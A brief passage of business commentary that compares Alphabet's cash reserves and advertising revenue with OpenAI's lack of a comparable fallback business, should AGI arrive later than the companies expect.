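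Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and its advertising business still makes money. If AGI arrives later than Alphabet expects, the company could probably survive, though its shareholders would lose a great deal. The same delay could threaten OpenAI's survival, because OpenAI has no comparable business to fall back on.
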